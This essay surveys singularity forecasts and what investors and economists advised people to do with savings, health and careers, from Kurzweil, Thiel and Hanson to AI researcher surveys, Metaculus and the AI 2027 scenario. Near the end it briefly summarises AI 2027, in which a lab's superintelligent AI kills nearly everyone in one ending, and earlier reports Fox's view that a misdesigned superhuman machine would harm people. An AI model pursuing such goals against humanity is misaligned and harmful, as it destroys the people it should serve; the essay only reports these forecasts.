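Kurzweil's main personal preparation was to try to stay alive. He was 78 in March 2026, so he will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He wrote *Fantastic Voyage*, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, with the doctor Terry Grossman, and became known for taking hundreds of supplements a day. He plans to stay healthy until biotechnology can slow ageing, and then to live until nanotechnology can do better. He expects medicine to add more than a year to life expectancy every year by the early 2030s. A man with ten years left would live another twenty if medicine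 added six months for every year he lived, and would always have ten years left if it added a full year.

Looking after one's health is a safer plan than spending one's pension, because good health is worth having even if there is no singularity. This reasoning supports exercise more than it supports taking hundreds of pills.

A longer life also costs more. Fox suggested buying an annuity, a contract under which an insurance company pays a fixed income for life, before insurers notice that people are living longer. If $100,000 buys $7,000 a year, someone who lives another 20 years collects $140,000 and someone who lives another 60 collects $420,000. But inflation would wipe out most of the value of the later payments, and an insurer whose customers all lived that long might go bankrupt.

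### Modis on milestones and S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to the evidence that progress in general is speeding up. Much of it consists of lists of milestones that get closer together toward the present, but somebody has to choose the milestones, and recent events are easier to remember. If a historian picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years before her own time, each gap is half the one before, and the series converges on the year she is writing. A historian in 1500 could have made the same kind of list and concluded that history was about to reach its climax.

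In his 2005 book, Kurzweil tried to avoid this problem by combining fifteen lists by different people, which Modis had collected. That removes one author's preferences, but not a bias towards recent events that all the authors share.

Modis also argued that apparent exponential growth is usually the early part of an S-curve, and that technological progress as a whole will level off too. Kurzweil agreed that each technology levels off, but not that the whole sequence does, since computing had already moved to a new technology four times. He added that the physical limits are far away, estimating that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations a second without producing much heat.

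Distant limits leave room for new technologies, but engineers may not find them in time. Four successful changes of technology are a small sample, and Kurzweil's schedule also depends on doubling times continuing to get shorter.

### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not come by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch.

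Allen thought that neuroscience would have to speed up enormously for scientists to understand the brain in detail by 2045. He expected a "complexity brake" instead. The more scientists learn about a system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to learn more. Computing could keep getting cheaper while neuroscience slowed down.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. In the book, he had argued that a whole region of the brain can be simpler to describe than one of its cells. Similarly, a model of how the pancreas regulates insulin is much simpler than a full model of a single cell. He had also pointed out that the human genome holds only about 800 million bytes, which compress to between 30 and 100 million. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify them one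 by one and must rely on patterns that repeat many times.

The genome argument gives a maximum length for the instructions for building a brain, but no estimate of how long it will take to find them. A ten-digit code is short, but guessing it could take billions of tries.

The fastest progress came from neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples. They were built from scratch, without a complete map of the brain. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* recalls that weak computers held back early versions in the 1960s, but Kurzweil never doubted that computers would catch up. The outline of his 2024 book dates the breakthrough to about 2010, when computing became cheap enough. His price curve proved a better guide than his plan for the software. Allen may have been right about neuroscience, but it held AI back much less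 than he expected.

### Aaronson's distant singularity

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) accepted that superhuman AI and mind uploads are compatible with the known laws of physics, but he did not expect them before 2045, or even 2300. In his own field, researchers can often state a problem precisely and still have no idea how to solve it or how long that will take. He preferred to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. He also thought that progress in transport and energy had slowed, and that war or environmental damage might stop progress altogether. Forced to guess, he said human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia.

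Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that aeroplanes and atomic reactors had looked fifty years off or impossible even five years before the first ones were built. He also rejected Kurzweil's use of Moore's law to predict when human-level AI would arrive, an objection he later developed in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

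AI has since advanced much faster than Aaronson's guess implied, but that doesn't answer Yudkowsky's criticism of Kurzweil. The decade Kurzweil allowed for software was a guess, even if human-level AI does arrive in 2029.

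## Investors and economists consider the singularity, 2007 to 2013

While computer scientists argued over Kurzweil's dates, some investors and economists asked what people should do with their money if he was right. Several attended the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute had started in 2006. In *Machine Intelligence*, a Forbes report on the 2009 meeting in New York, Myers (2009) described meeting two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London for the weekend because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments.

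The predicted dates were close enough to affect ordinary decisions. In *Will machines outsmart man?*, an account of the October 2008 meeting in San Jose, Grossman (2008) reported that Vinge still expected a singularity by 2030, Kurzweil favoured 2045, and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, said it would come before 2050. Someone who took out a 30-year mortgage that month would finish paying it in 2038, after Vinge's date.

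### Thiel on investing when the world might end

Peter Thiel co-founded the payment company PayPal, invested early in Facebook and ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital. He had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000. In a talk at the 2007 summit, he said that a singularity would bring either the biggest boom ever or a disaster that left nothing to invest in. He thought both extremes were more likely than people assumed, and he expected a series of large booms and busts along the way.

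Thiel developed the argument in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, an essay published by the Hoover Institution (2008). AI plays a small part in it. He listed murderous robots among possible catastrophes, along with runaway global warming and engineered viruses, and the good outcome he hoped for was peaceful globalization. He defined a "secular apocalypse" as a world where capitalism fails, which includes both human extinction and wars that drive rich countries into fascism or anarchy. He argued that nobody can profit by betting on such a world, because even gold coins in a locked chest would buy nothing if it came, and the pessimist would miss the gains from ordinary investments if it didn't.

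Thiel imagined a share that would be worth $100 if globalization succeeded, which had a one-in-ten chance. He described the alternative as "too terrible to consider". The share's expected value was $10, but it would be worth $100 in every world where investors survived, so he asked whether it would make sense to pay any price up to $100.

That depends on what else the buyer could do with the money. If she would otherwise keep it in a bank, the deposit would be as worthless as the share in the nine bad cases, so only the good case matters, and any price below $100 is a bargain, leaving interest aside. But if she would otherwise spend the money on dinners, she would enjoy them in all ten cases. Paying $100 for the share means giving up those dinners for a one-in-ten chance of getting her money back. People can use Thiel's reasoning to choose how to invest money they have already decided to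 save, but it doesn't give them a reason to save it.

The example also leaves out middling results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the share is worth $100, a 30% chance that the world muddles through and it is worth $10, and a 60% chance of apocalypse. Ignoring the apocalypse, the share is worth

(0.1 × $100 + 0.3 × $10) / 0.4 = $32.50.

A buyer who paid $100 and survived would have a three-in-four chance of having lost 90% of the money.

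Thiel knew how badly such bets could go. In 1720, French speculators bid up the Mississippi Company, which had trading rights in Louisiana, until it was worth almost as much as France itself, though only a few thousand French people lived in the territory. Thiel reckoned that by 2007 the land was worth more than all of France, but the speculators had captured almost none of that wealth. People who buy technology shares because they expect a singularity could likewise be right about the technology's value and still not profit from it.

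Thiel treated the recent booms in Japan, internet shares, housing and China as parts of a single "Great Boom", which was either not a bubble at all or the last and greatest one. He suggested that at the internet boom's peak in March 2000, investors had seen clearly that the old economy was doomed. Yet in early 2000 investors had barely noticed Google, which by 2007 was the largest of the new internet businesses. In a footnote, Thiel pointed out that someone who believes in twenty years of growth can wait a year before buying and still collect most of the gains.

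Thiel advised looking for investments that would do surprisingly well if no catastrophe came. One candidate was selling insurance against large disasters. In a year without such a disaster, the insurer keeps the premiums. After a disaster as large as the September 11 attacks, insurers can raise their prices and may end up better off. After something larger, such as a nuclear bomb, Thiel expected governments to bail insurers out or cancel some of the policies, and after the largest catastrophes nobody would be left to claim. He noted that Warren Buffett had moved his company, Berkshire Hathaway, towards this business.

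The bailout is the doubtful step, because a government can save an insurer's customers without saving its shareholders. In September 2008, for example, the American government rescued the insurer AIG but took a stake of almost 80% in the company.

Thiel distrusted investments that merely had the right label. He expected Chinese companies that sold shares to foreigners to do worse than those that Communist Party insiders kept for themselves. He thought Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Cisco and HP were "effectively short innovation", meaning they gained from small changes in technology but stood to lose from big ones. Naam had recommended three of those companies to the Extropians in 1997 as a bet on rapid technological change. Most readers could not buy shares in the younger internet companies instead, because hardly any had sold shares to the public.

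In October 2009, Thiel told the New York summit that the recession was really a technology crisis. According to Myers, he argued that all credit is a claim on the future. Banks lend because they expect borrowers to repay more later, so a severe credit crisis means that people overestimated growth. If so, the danger for investors was that technology would advance too slowly, a different worry from the one in his 2007 talk.

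### Hanson on the next era of growth

Robin Hanson published his forecast, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in June 2008 as part of a special report on the singularity in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. He described economic history as a few long eras of steady growth separated by sudden accelerations. The table gives his figures, which measure population for the hunting era and mainly economic output after that.

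| Era | Time to double | Speed compared with the era before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times | 10 so far |

Kurzweil thought growth was constantly speeding up. Hanson found little support for that in the historical data, which showed fairly steady world growth from 1950 to 2003 despite all the new technology. He thought only a very rare innovation, like those behind farming and industry, changes the growth rate.

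Hanson wrote that if the next acceleration resembled the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast, and the world economy would double in a week to a month. But dividing his current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His published range would be right if the economy now doubled every five years. Over a year, an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every week grows more than four quadrillion-fold.

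Hanson's date has a similar problem. If each era lasts for roughly the same number of doublings, the next era is already overdue. He also suggested a comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and concluded that the transition should come by around 2075. But six more doublings at 15 years each take 90 years, which would put the transition close to 2100. Two accelerations are very little evidence for any date. Hanson wrote that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, and he thought it would also be foolish to ignore them.

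For someone with savings, the warning time matters as much as the date. Hanson expected that if the change were as gradual, relative to the length of its era, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might be a million times as large. A person who waited for proof would have about three years to buy assets, while everyone else was trying to buy the same ones.

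Hanson argued that only cheap machine workers could cause such a jump. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of the American economy, so even huge improvements in factories would not change the total much, while wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. As in his 1994 argument, he expected the first human-level machines to be uploads.

He compared jobs to a landscape with the sea rising around it, where machines do the jobs under water and people do those on dry land. A small rise in the water hurts some workers and helps others. Cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Once machines were almost as capable as people, the water would reach the edge of a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. If machines took over every job, wages would fall so low that most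 people could not live on them.

Owners of real estate, and of businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Interest rates would be similarly high, so lenders would do well too. Hanson thought that any small part of this wealth would be enough to live comfortably "somewhere". If $10,000 doubles every three months, it becomes $2.56 million in two years. But someone who invested in the wrong company could still lose everything they put in, because fast growth would also bankrupt firms that relied on older methods.

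The article was more specific about land than his 1994 advice. The tiny robots in their skyscrapers would pay rents that few humans could afford, and fast growth would favour goods made nearby over goods that spend weeks on a ship. Both are reasons to own land that machine workers would want, which might be far from the owner's home.

The economist Arnold Kling (2008) doubted that uploads were possible. He imagined replacing his brain with a computer and asking it to catch a baseball. He had learned to catch by living in his own body, and he couldn't see how a machine that had never done so would manage it. A reader replied that the copied patterns had lived in his body, which seems right because an upload copies a brain that has already learned the skill. Kling's objection is stronger against AI that programmers write from scratch.

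Another reader asked what it could mean for the economy to double in a month, and how billions of poor people would earn enough to spend so much. Kling answered that the economy would produce twice as many real goods each month, and that the growth of the past fifty years would have looked just as ridiculous in 1500. He didn't answer the question about poor people. Output could grow even if they spent nothing, because owners could use their profits to buy more machines, which also count as output. Fast growth therefore would not guarantee that most people shared in it.

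### Gold and cheap hobbies

In October 2009, the economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, considered where someone with $10 million could most safely put it in a world of extreme surprises. He recommended that the person spread the money across currencies, buy various kinds of government securities, hold $1.5 million in gold, "and otherwise not invest at all". He also recommended investing in some cheap hobbies, and warned that remote land would be worthless in a real crisis because of transport costs. Kling quoted Cowen's answer and commented on it on Econlib.

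Kling was less sure about the government securities, because one possible surprise was a wave of defaults by the governments of America, Europe and other rich countries. Gold might protect its owner then, but Kling would also consider land in places that were likely to stay safe. Those places were hard to identify, since China could threaten Singapore, for example, if the United States became very weak. He thought the right combination of insurance policies, covering long-term care and perhaps bad results from genetic tests, would be valuable too.

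Neither Cowen nor Kling expected a singularity. Cowen believed that machines would "never outcompete humans across the board". Kling thought most human intelligence consists of knowledge that people acquire through their senses and can't put into words, so programmers couldn't simply write it down. He expected bioengineering to change the world more than computers would. Commenters objected that computers can also learn from experience, and Hanson added that a mind uploaded to a computer would inherit the original person's unspoken knowledge.

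Their portfolio suits a financial panic much better than a boom in machine labour. It contains no shares, so in Hanson's scenario most of the owner's money would earn interest that governments had fixed in advance while the economy doubled every few months. One of Kling's readers reasoned from the opposite premise. If the price of intelligence fell towards zero, the reader would bet on physical things, "the rarer and more dispersed the better", because a clever machine still couldn't make more of them cheaply.

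The best part of the advice was to take up cheap hobbies. Kling explained that the cost of living would be low except for competition over status. His own friends had spent their money on houses in expensive neighbourhoods, private schools, weddings and bar mitzvahs. People who learned to enjoy competing in cheaper ways could live on very little. If a retired person can safely spend 4% of her savings each year, she needs $1.5 million to spend $60,000 a year but only $500,000 to spend $20,000. She can start developing cheap tastes without having $10 million, and they help whether she loses her job to a machine or retires at 65.

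### Miller on what people do when they expect a singularity

James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts who wrote a column for the magazine *BetterInvesting*, studied the effects of the forecast itself. He mainly argued that belief in a coming singularity would change behaviour whether or not the singularity came.

Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, described Miller's talk at the San Jose summit. Miller supposed that people came to expect something like paradise, with much longer lives, within 20 or 30 years. They would take fewer risks, because they would lose much more by dying just before it arrived. More people would sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, because they would expect to be revived within decades instead of centuries. They would avoid long-term investments and any long training that technology was about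 to make unnecessary, such as learning a foreign language.

Miller also expected people to save less for retirement, which would raise interest rates and change mortgage patterns, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008). Believers would spend more on safer cars and on machines that made construction work less dangerous. Grossman thought Miller sounded "evangelical" and noted that Miller reviewed investment strategies while assuming that nobody would need a retirement fund.

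Interest rates would rise if people expected to be much richer, because they would lend less and borrow more against their future wealth. If a lender expects to be ten times as rich in 20 years, and an extra dollar will matter a tenth as much to her then, she will lend a dollar only if she gets ten back, which is an interest rate of about 12% a year. Fear of extinction also raises rates. A lender who sees a 50% chance that nobody will be alive in 20 years to repay her wants twice as much back if people survive, which adds about 3.5% a year.

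Businesses might push interest rates down instead. *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (Danaylov, 2013) lists a scenario from Miller's book in which firms reconsider their investments because they expect intense "creative destruction", with new methods continually making old ones worthless. A factory that costs $10 million and earns $1 million a year takes ten years to pay for itself. A firm that expects a rival to make the factory obsolete in six years won't borrow the money to build it. Interest rates would rise before a singularity only if savers cut their saving more than businesses cut their borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later used real interest rates to test whether investors expect advanced AI.

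Miller was partly predicting that believers would save less, and a sensible person might save more instead. If other people stop saving and rates rise to 12%, $10,000 grows to about $100,000 in 20 years, compared with about $18,000 at 3%. The higher return does little for somebody who will be ten times as rich anyway, but it could support somebody whose wages have disappeared.

In *Singularity Rising*, Miller (2012) considered a future in which people merge with machines and become fantastically wealthy and nearly immortal. In another of the scenarios Danaylov lists, billions of cheap AIs drive human wages down to almost nothing and make investors rich. Giving up on retirement saving would be disastrous in this second scenario, though harmless in the first.

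A big mortgage has the same weakness. A believer might want to borrow as much as possible at a fixed rate, before interest rates rise, and repay the loan when she is rich. But she would still owe the money if she lost her job to machines before they made her rich.

The advice about training depends on how soon a person's occupation disappears. If a four-year course costs $200,000 in fees and lost pay and then raises a person's income by $20,000 a year, it pays for itself 14 years after it starts, leaving out interest. If the occupation disappears in 20 to 30 years, as in Miller's talk, the person still comes out ahead by between $120,000 and $320,000. The training would lose money only if the occupation disappeared much sooner or the course raised income by much less.

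In *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, a guest post for a religion blog, Miller was confident that some kind of singularity would come. Like Vinge, he pointed to the many routes to greater intelligence and the strong incentives to pursue them. He also cited the beliefs of Thiel, Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page, because they had been good at predicting technology. Their success is weak evidence for a singularity, since a person can pick good companies for the next ten years without knowing when a machine will become more intelligent than every human.

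Miller later became much more pessimistic. In Khan's *James Miller*, a podcast interview from more than ten years after the book, he gave a 10% chance that people would become immortal and a 90% chance that AI would push humanity aside. He expected one or two very good decades first, in which people would have to change careers about every five years, and thought humans would become obsolete around 2050. At that pace, the four-year course in the example would be a bad purchase, because it would return only $100,000 before the student had to retrain. A pension would be of little use after 2050 in either the paradise he had once expected or the near-extinction he now expected. It could still help before then, especially anyone who struggled to find another career.

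Miller kept working on expectations. His CV lists a 2016 article arguing that genetically enhancing children could raise interest rates, and a later book chapter on how AI's potential affects present behaviour. It also lists him as an adviser to the board of the cryonics organisation Alcor from December 2016.

### Fox's three-part hedge

Joshua Fox, a software developer at IBM and research associate of the Singularity Institute, argued in 2011 that people with so much in common gave such different advice because they belonged to different schools of thought about the singularity. Buying a market or technology fund makes sense for a believer in accelerating change, but a believer in the event horizon should expect words like "savings" and "pension" to lose their meaning, and so has no reason to save or pay into a pension.

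Fox illustrated the event horizon case with followers of the American preacher William Miller, who expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. Many sold their possessions beforehand. Fox couldn't see the point, since the money would be as useless as the possessions. When the world didn't end, people who had given away the proceeds had nothing to live on.

The third school, believers in an intelligence explosion, care no more about their pensions, but they think people can influence the result. In their view, a superhuman machine will either work for human welfare or pursue other goals that probably harm people severely, depending on how its builders design the first version. Fox reported that the Singularity Institute's employees had no retirement savings plan and instead worked on improving the odds of a good outcome.

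He thought that paying for such research could be the best choice even for a selfish person if the outcome was bound to be either wonderful or terrible, if a single laboratory could determine which, and if ordinary investments were going to become meaningless anyway. He recognised that each person would prefer to let somebody else pay, and he called the combination of conditions "a very long shot".

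It is less likely to succeed than he suggested. Suppose a woman values her own survival at $10 million. A $1,000 donation is worth making for selfish reasons only if it raises her chance of surviving by at least one in ten thousand. If every donation helped that much, 10,000 donations totaling $10 million would turn certain death into certain survival. Nobody had grounds for thinking the problem could be solved so cheaply. The case is far stronger for an altruist. A donation that improves everyone's chances by only one in a billion is worth one cent to the donor, but about $70 million to the seven billion people alive in 2011, if each valued survival as highly as she does.

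Fox ended by recommending a mix of ordinary investments (which would also be useful if all the talk of a singularity was "poppycock"), a diversified set of investments in the newest technology, and donations to long-term research on making the future go well. He didn't say how much to put into each, so readers had to decide based on which school they believed and how strongly.

### Where the advice conflicts

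| | When a singularity might come | What has to keep working | Who gains | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | No date | Markets, in any future worth planning for | Owners of whatever makes peace and growth possible | Buy what does well if there is no catastrophe |
| Hanson | By about 2075, with perhaps three years' warning | Property rights, throughout the change | Owners of land and machine businesses, and lenders | Own at least a small share beforehand |
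| Cowen and Kling | Both doubted that it would | Some governments and currencies | People with savings and low expenses | Hold currencies, government securities and gold, and live cheaply |
| Miller | Perhaps within 20 to 30 years | Very little if everyone becomes rich, property rights if wages collapse | Everyone, or only investors | Stay alive, and avoid long commitments |
| Fox | In the coming decades | Depends on the school | Depends on the school | Hedge between the schools |

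The forecasters disagreed most clearly about government bonds. These were central to Cowen's portfolio, but Hanson and Miller both expected interest rates to rise, which hurts anyone who has already lent at a lower rate. A $100 bond that pays 3% a year for 30 years is worth about $34 if rates rise to 10%, because buyers can earn more elsewhere. Bonds that mature within a few months would avoid most of the loss. Their owner could then lend again at the new rate, and might do very well in Hanson's economy, provided the government still paid its debts.

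Thiel and Miller disagreed about prices, even though both thought investors might expect either paradise or disaster. Thiel thought the lack of alternatives could push share prices to extremes, while Miller expected people to spend instead. In Thiel's example, if everyone believed there was only a one-in-ten chance of a future with money in it, few people would pay $100 today for a share worth $100 in that future. They would rather spend the money on dinners, and the price would fall towards $10. Prices could stay high only if people kept saving out of habit, or if their employers and pension funds saved for them.

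Thiel considered gold useless in an apocalypse, while Cowen put 15% of the money into it. Both can be right, because Thiel's example leaves out the moderate disasters gold is meant for, in which governments stop paying their debts but shops stay open.

Hanson, Cowen and Kling disagreed less about land than it seems. Hanson liked real estate, Cowen dismissed remote land, and Kling wanted land somewhere safe, so all three could agree on a building plot in a well-governed city. The plot would be worth nothing to its owner if the city's courts stopped recognising her title. Hanson's advice depended on property rights surviving the fastest economic change in history, when most people would have lost their wages but could still vote. He had discussed compensation for the losers elsewhere, but in his 2008 article he gave only one reason why a majority would let the owners keep their gains, which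 was that he expected a small part of the wealth to be enough for everyone.

The dates would have led a young reader to very different plans. A woman who was 30 in 2008 would turn 97 in 2075, so if Hanson's timing was right, she would first need to pay for an ordinary old age. On Miller's dates, the world might change when she was between 50 and 60, after she had made most of her pension contributions but before she could spend any of them.

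## Forecasts since 2012: surveys, scenarios and earlier dates

Vinge, Kurzweil and most earlier forecasters worked alone, usually from trends in computer prices. From 2012, researchers began asking large numbers of experts for dates and combining the answers. Most of these researchers avoided the word "singularity" and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they could define in a sentence or two. The Singularity Institute also dropped the word in 2013, when it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Later forecasters mostly wrote about AGI, or about superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than any person.

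Müller and Bostrom gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The typical respondent saw even odds of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. The respondents' dates for human-level machines were close to Kurzweil's date for the singularity itself.

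### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has helped run the largest series of surveys. Each time, the researchers wrote to people who had recently published in leading machine learning venues. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption, to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science. They asked separately when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

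*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which had a 21% response rate. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a rerun with almost identical questions. For the third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues looked for participants in six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

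| Survey taken | Researchers | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for every task hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019 that used a slightly different definition and also gave 2060. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year.

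The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the jump. But the same researchers' forecasts for nearer milestones barely changed. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got earlier forecast dates and 11 got later ones, and the average shift was one year. Perhaps many respondents had never thought hard about the distant date until ChatGPT prompted them to.

At least one of their early forecasts for a single task was too late. In 2016 they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022.

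The surveys also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of it and an 80% chance within thirty. The median respondent also gave about even odds that AI research done by AI would make technology advance more than ten times as fast within five years. These answers had been nearly the same in 2016 and 2022, although by 2023 researchers expected human-level machines much sooner.

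### The effect of wording

An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the question about tasks produced a date of 2047, and the question about occupations produced 2116, 69 years later. For a woman who was 30 in 2023, the first date would come at age 54, before most people retire, and the second long after her career had ended.

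Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Respondents to the occupations question had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have pictured physical work, or employers actually replacing people, even though they were told not to.

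The question format also made a large difference. Half the respondents named the years when they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest estimated the chance by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, or by 2040, and the second group's in 34 years, or by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight.

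The headline date also depends on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that they have to fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year. Suppose that two of five researchers are certain of human-level AI by 2045 and the other three give it a 20% chance. The average is 52%, so 2045 becomes the date with roughly even odds, though most of the group thought human-level AI by then was unlikely.

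The trend across the surveys is better evidence than any single date, because the wording stayed almost the same while the answers changed. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. That date is also useful, because people routinely insure themselves against much less likely events.

The surveys may miss the people who know most about the newest systems. Portfolio reports that only 10% of those contacted for the latest survey replied, and that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less. This matters because academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence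 Explosions*. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at these companies and often own shares in them.

By October 2026, some researchers thought AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in which 22% held this view and another 44% expected AGI within five years. But 52% said it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than matching that person on every task. It was also a small online poll, so it is weak evidence of what researchers as a whole think.

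### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can submit a prediction and change it at any time. Its best-known AGI question asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
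- It can control suitable robotic equipment to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from ordinary instructions.
- It scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice exam called MMLU.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS on its first attempt.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions fell from 50 years away to five years from 2025, even where the terms include robotics. This is a bigger shift than in surveys of researchers. The questions' precise terms let people judge whether a forecast came true, but they don't match a household's concerns well. A system could take over most office work without being able to build the car,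 or pass all four tests and still be too expensive or unreliable to employ.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. For this panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system can meet this definition even if it costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Employers would have little reason to replace workers at five times the cost, but if the price halved three times, the system would be cheaper than human labour.

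The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance only some years later.

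The panel's short-term forecasts soon seemed to underestimate progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert and finds the longest ones a model can complete reliably. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. Experts and superforecasters expected this to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured just over three hours in May, before the survey had closed.

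Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters were the most seriously wrong. They, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress, since what they predicted within six months took between six and 18. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though 18 months of progress on tests doesn't show how far AI still has to go.

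Some forecasters were more accurate over the short term. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in its survey about 2025 were roughly right about test scores and underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the group as, roughly, junior AI professionals already worried about AI's consequences. They could predict the next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what score human-level AI requires.

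### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It tells a story of the following few years, almost month by month, and gives a timetable for the intelligence explosion Good described.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to do AI research. In 2026 this makes its research progress 50% faster. By March 2027 the company has a superhuman programmer and runs hundreds of thousands of copies of it, but advances only about four times as fast as it would without AI, because the copies share a limited number of computers for experiments. The next system is better at choosing experiments, and by September it produces a year's worth of progress every week. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In one ending the AI kills nearly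 everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control of it.

Not all the authors expected this to happen in 2027. Kokotajlo's even-odds date was 2028 when the story came out, and in November 2025 he said "around 2030". The group then began publishing regular updates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, made the dates slightly earlier and changed the method.

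Until then, the group had mainly extrapolated METR's task lengths, but nobody knew what length would amount to a fully automated programmer. They came to prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtract one, so that no help counts as zero, and extrapolate the rest. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months.

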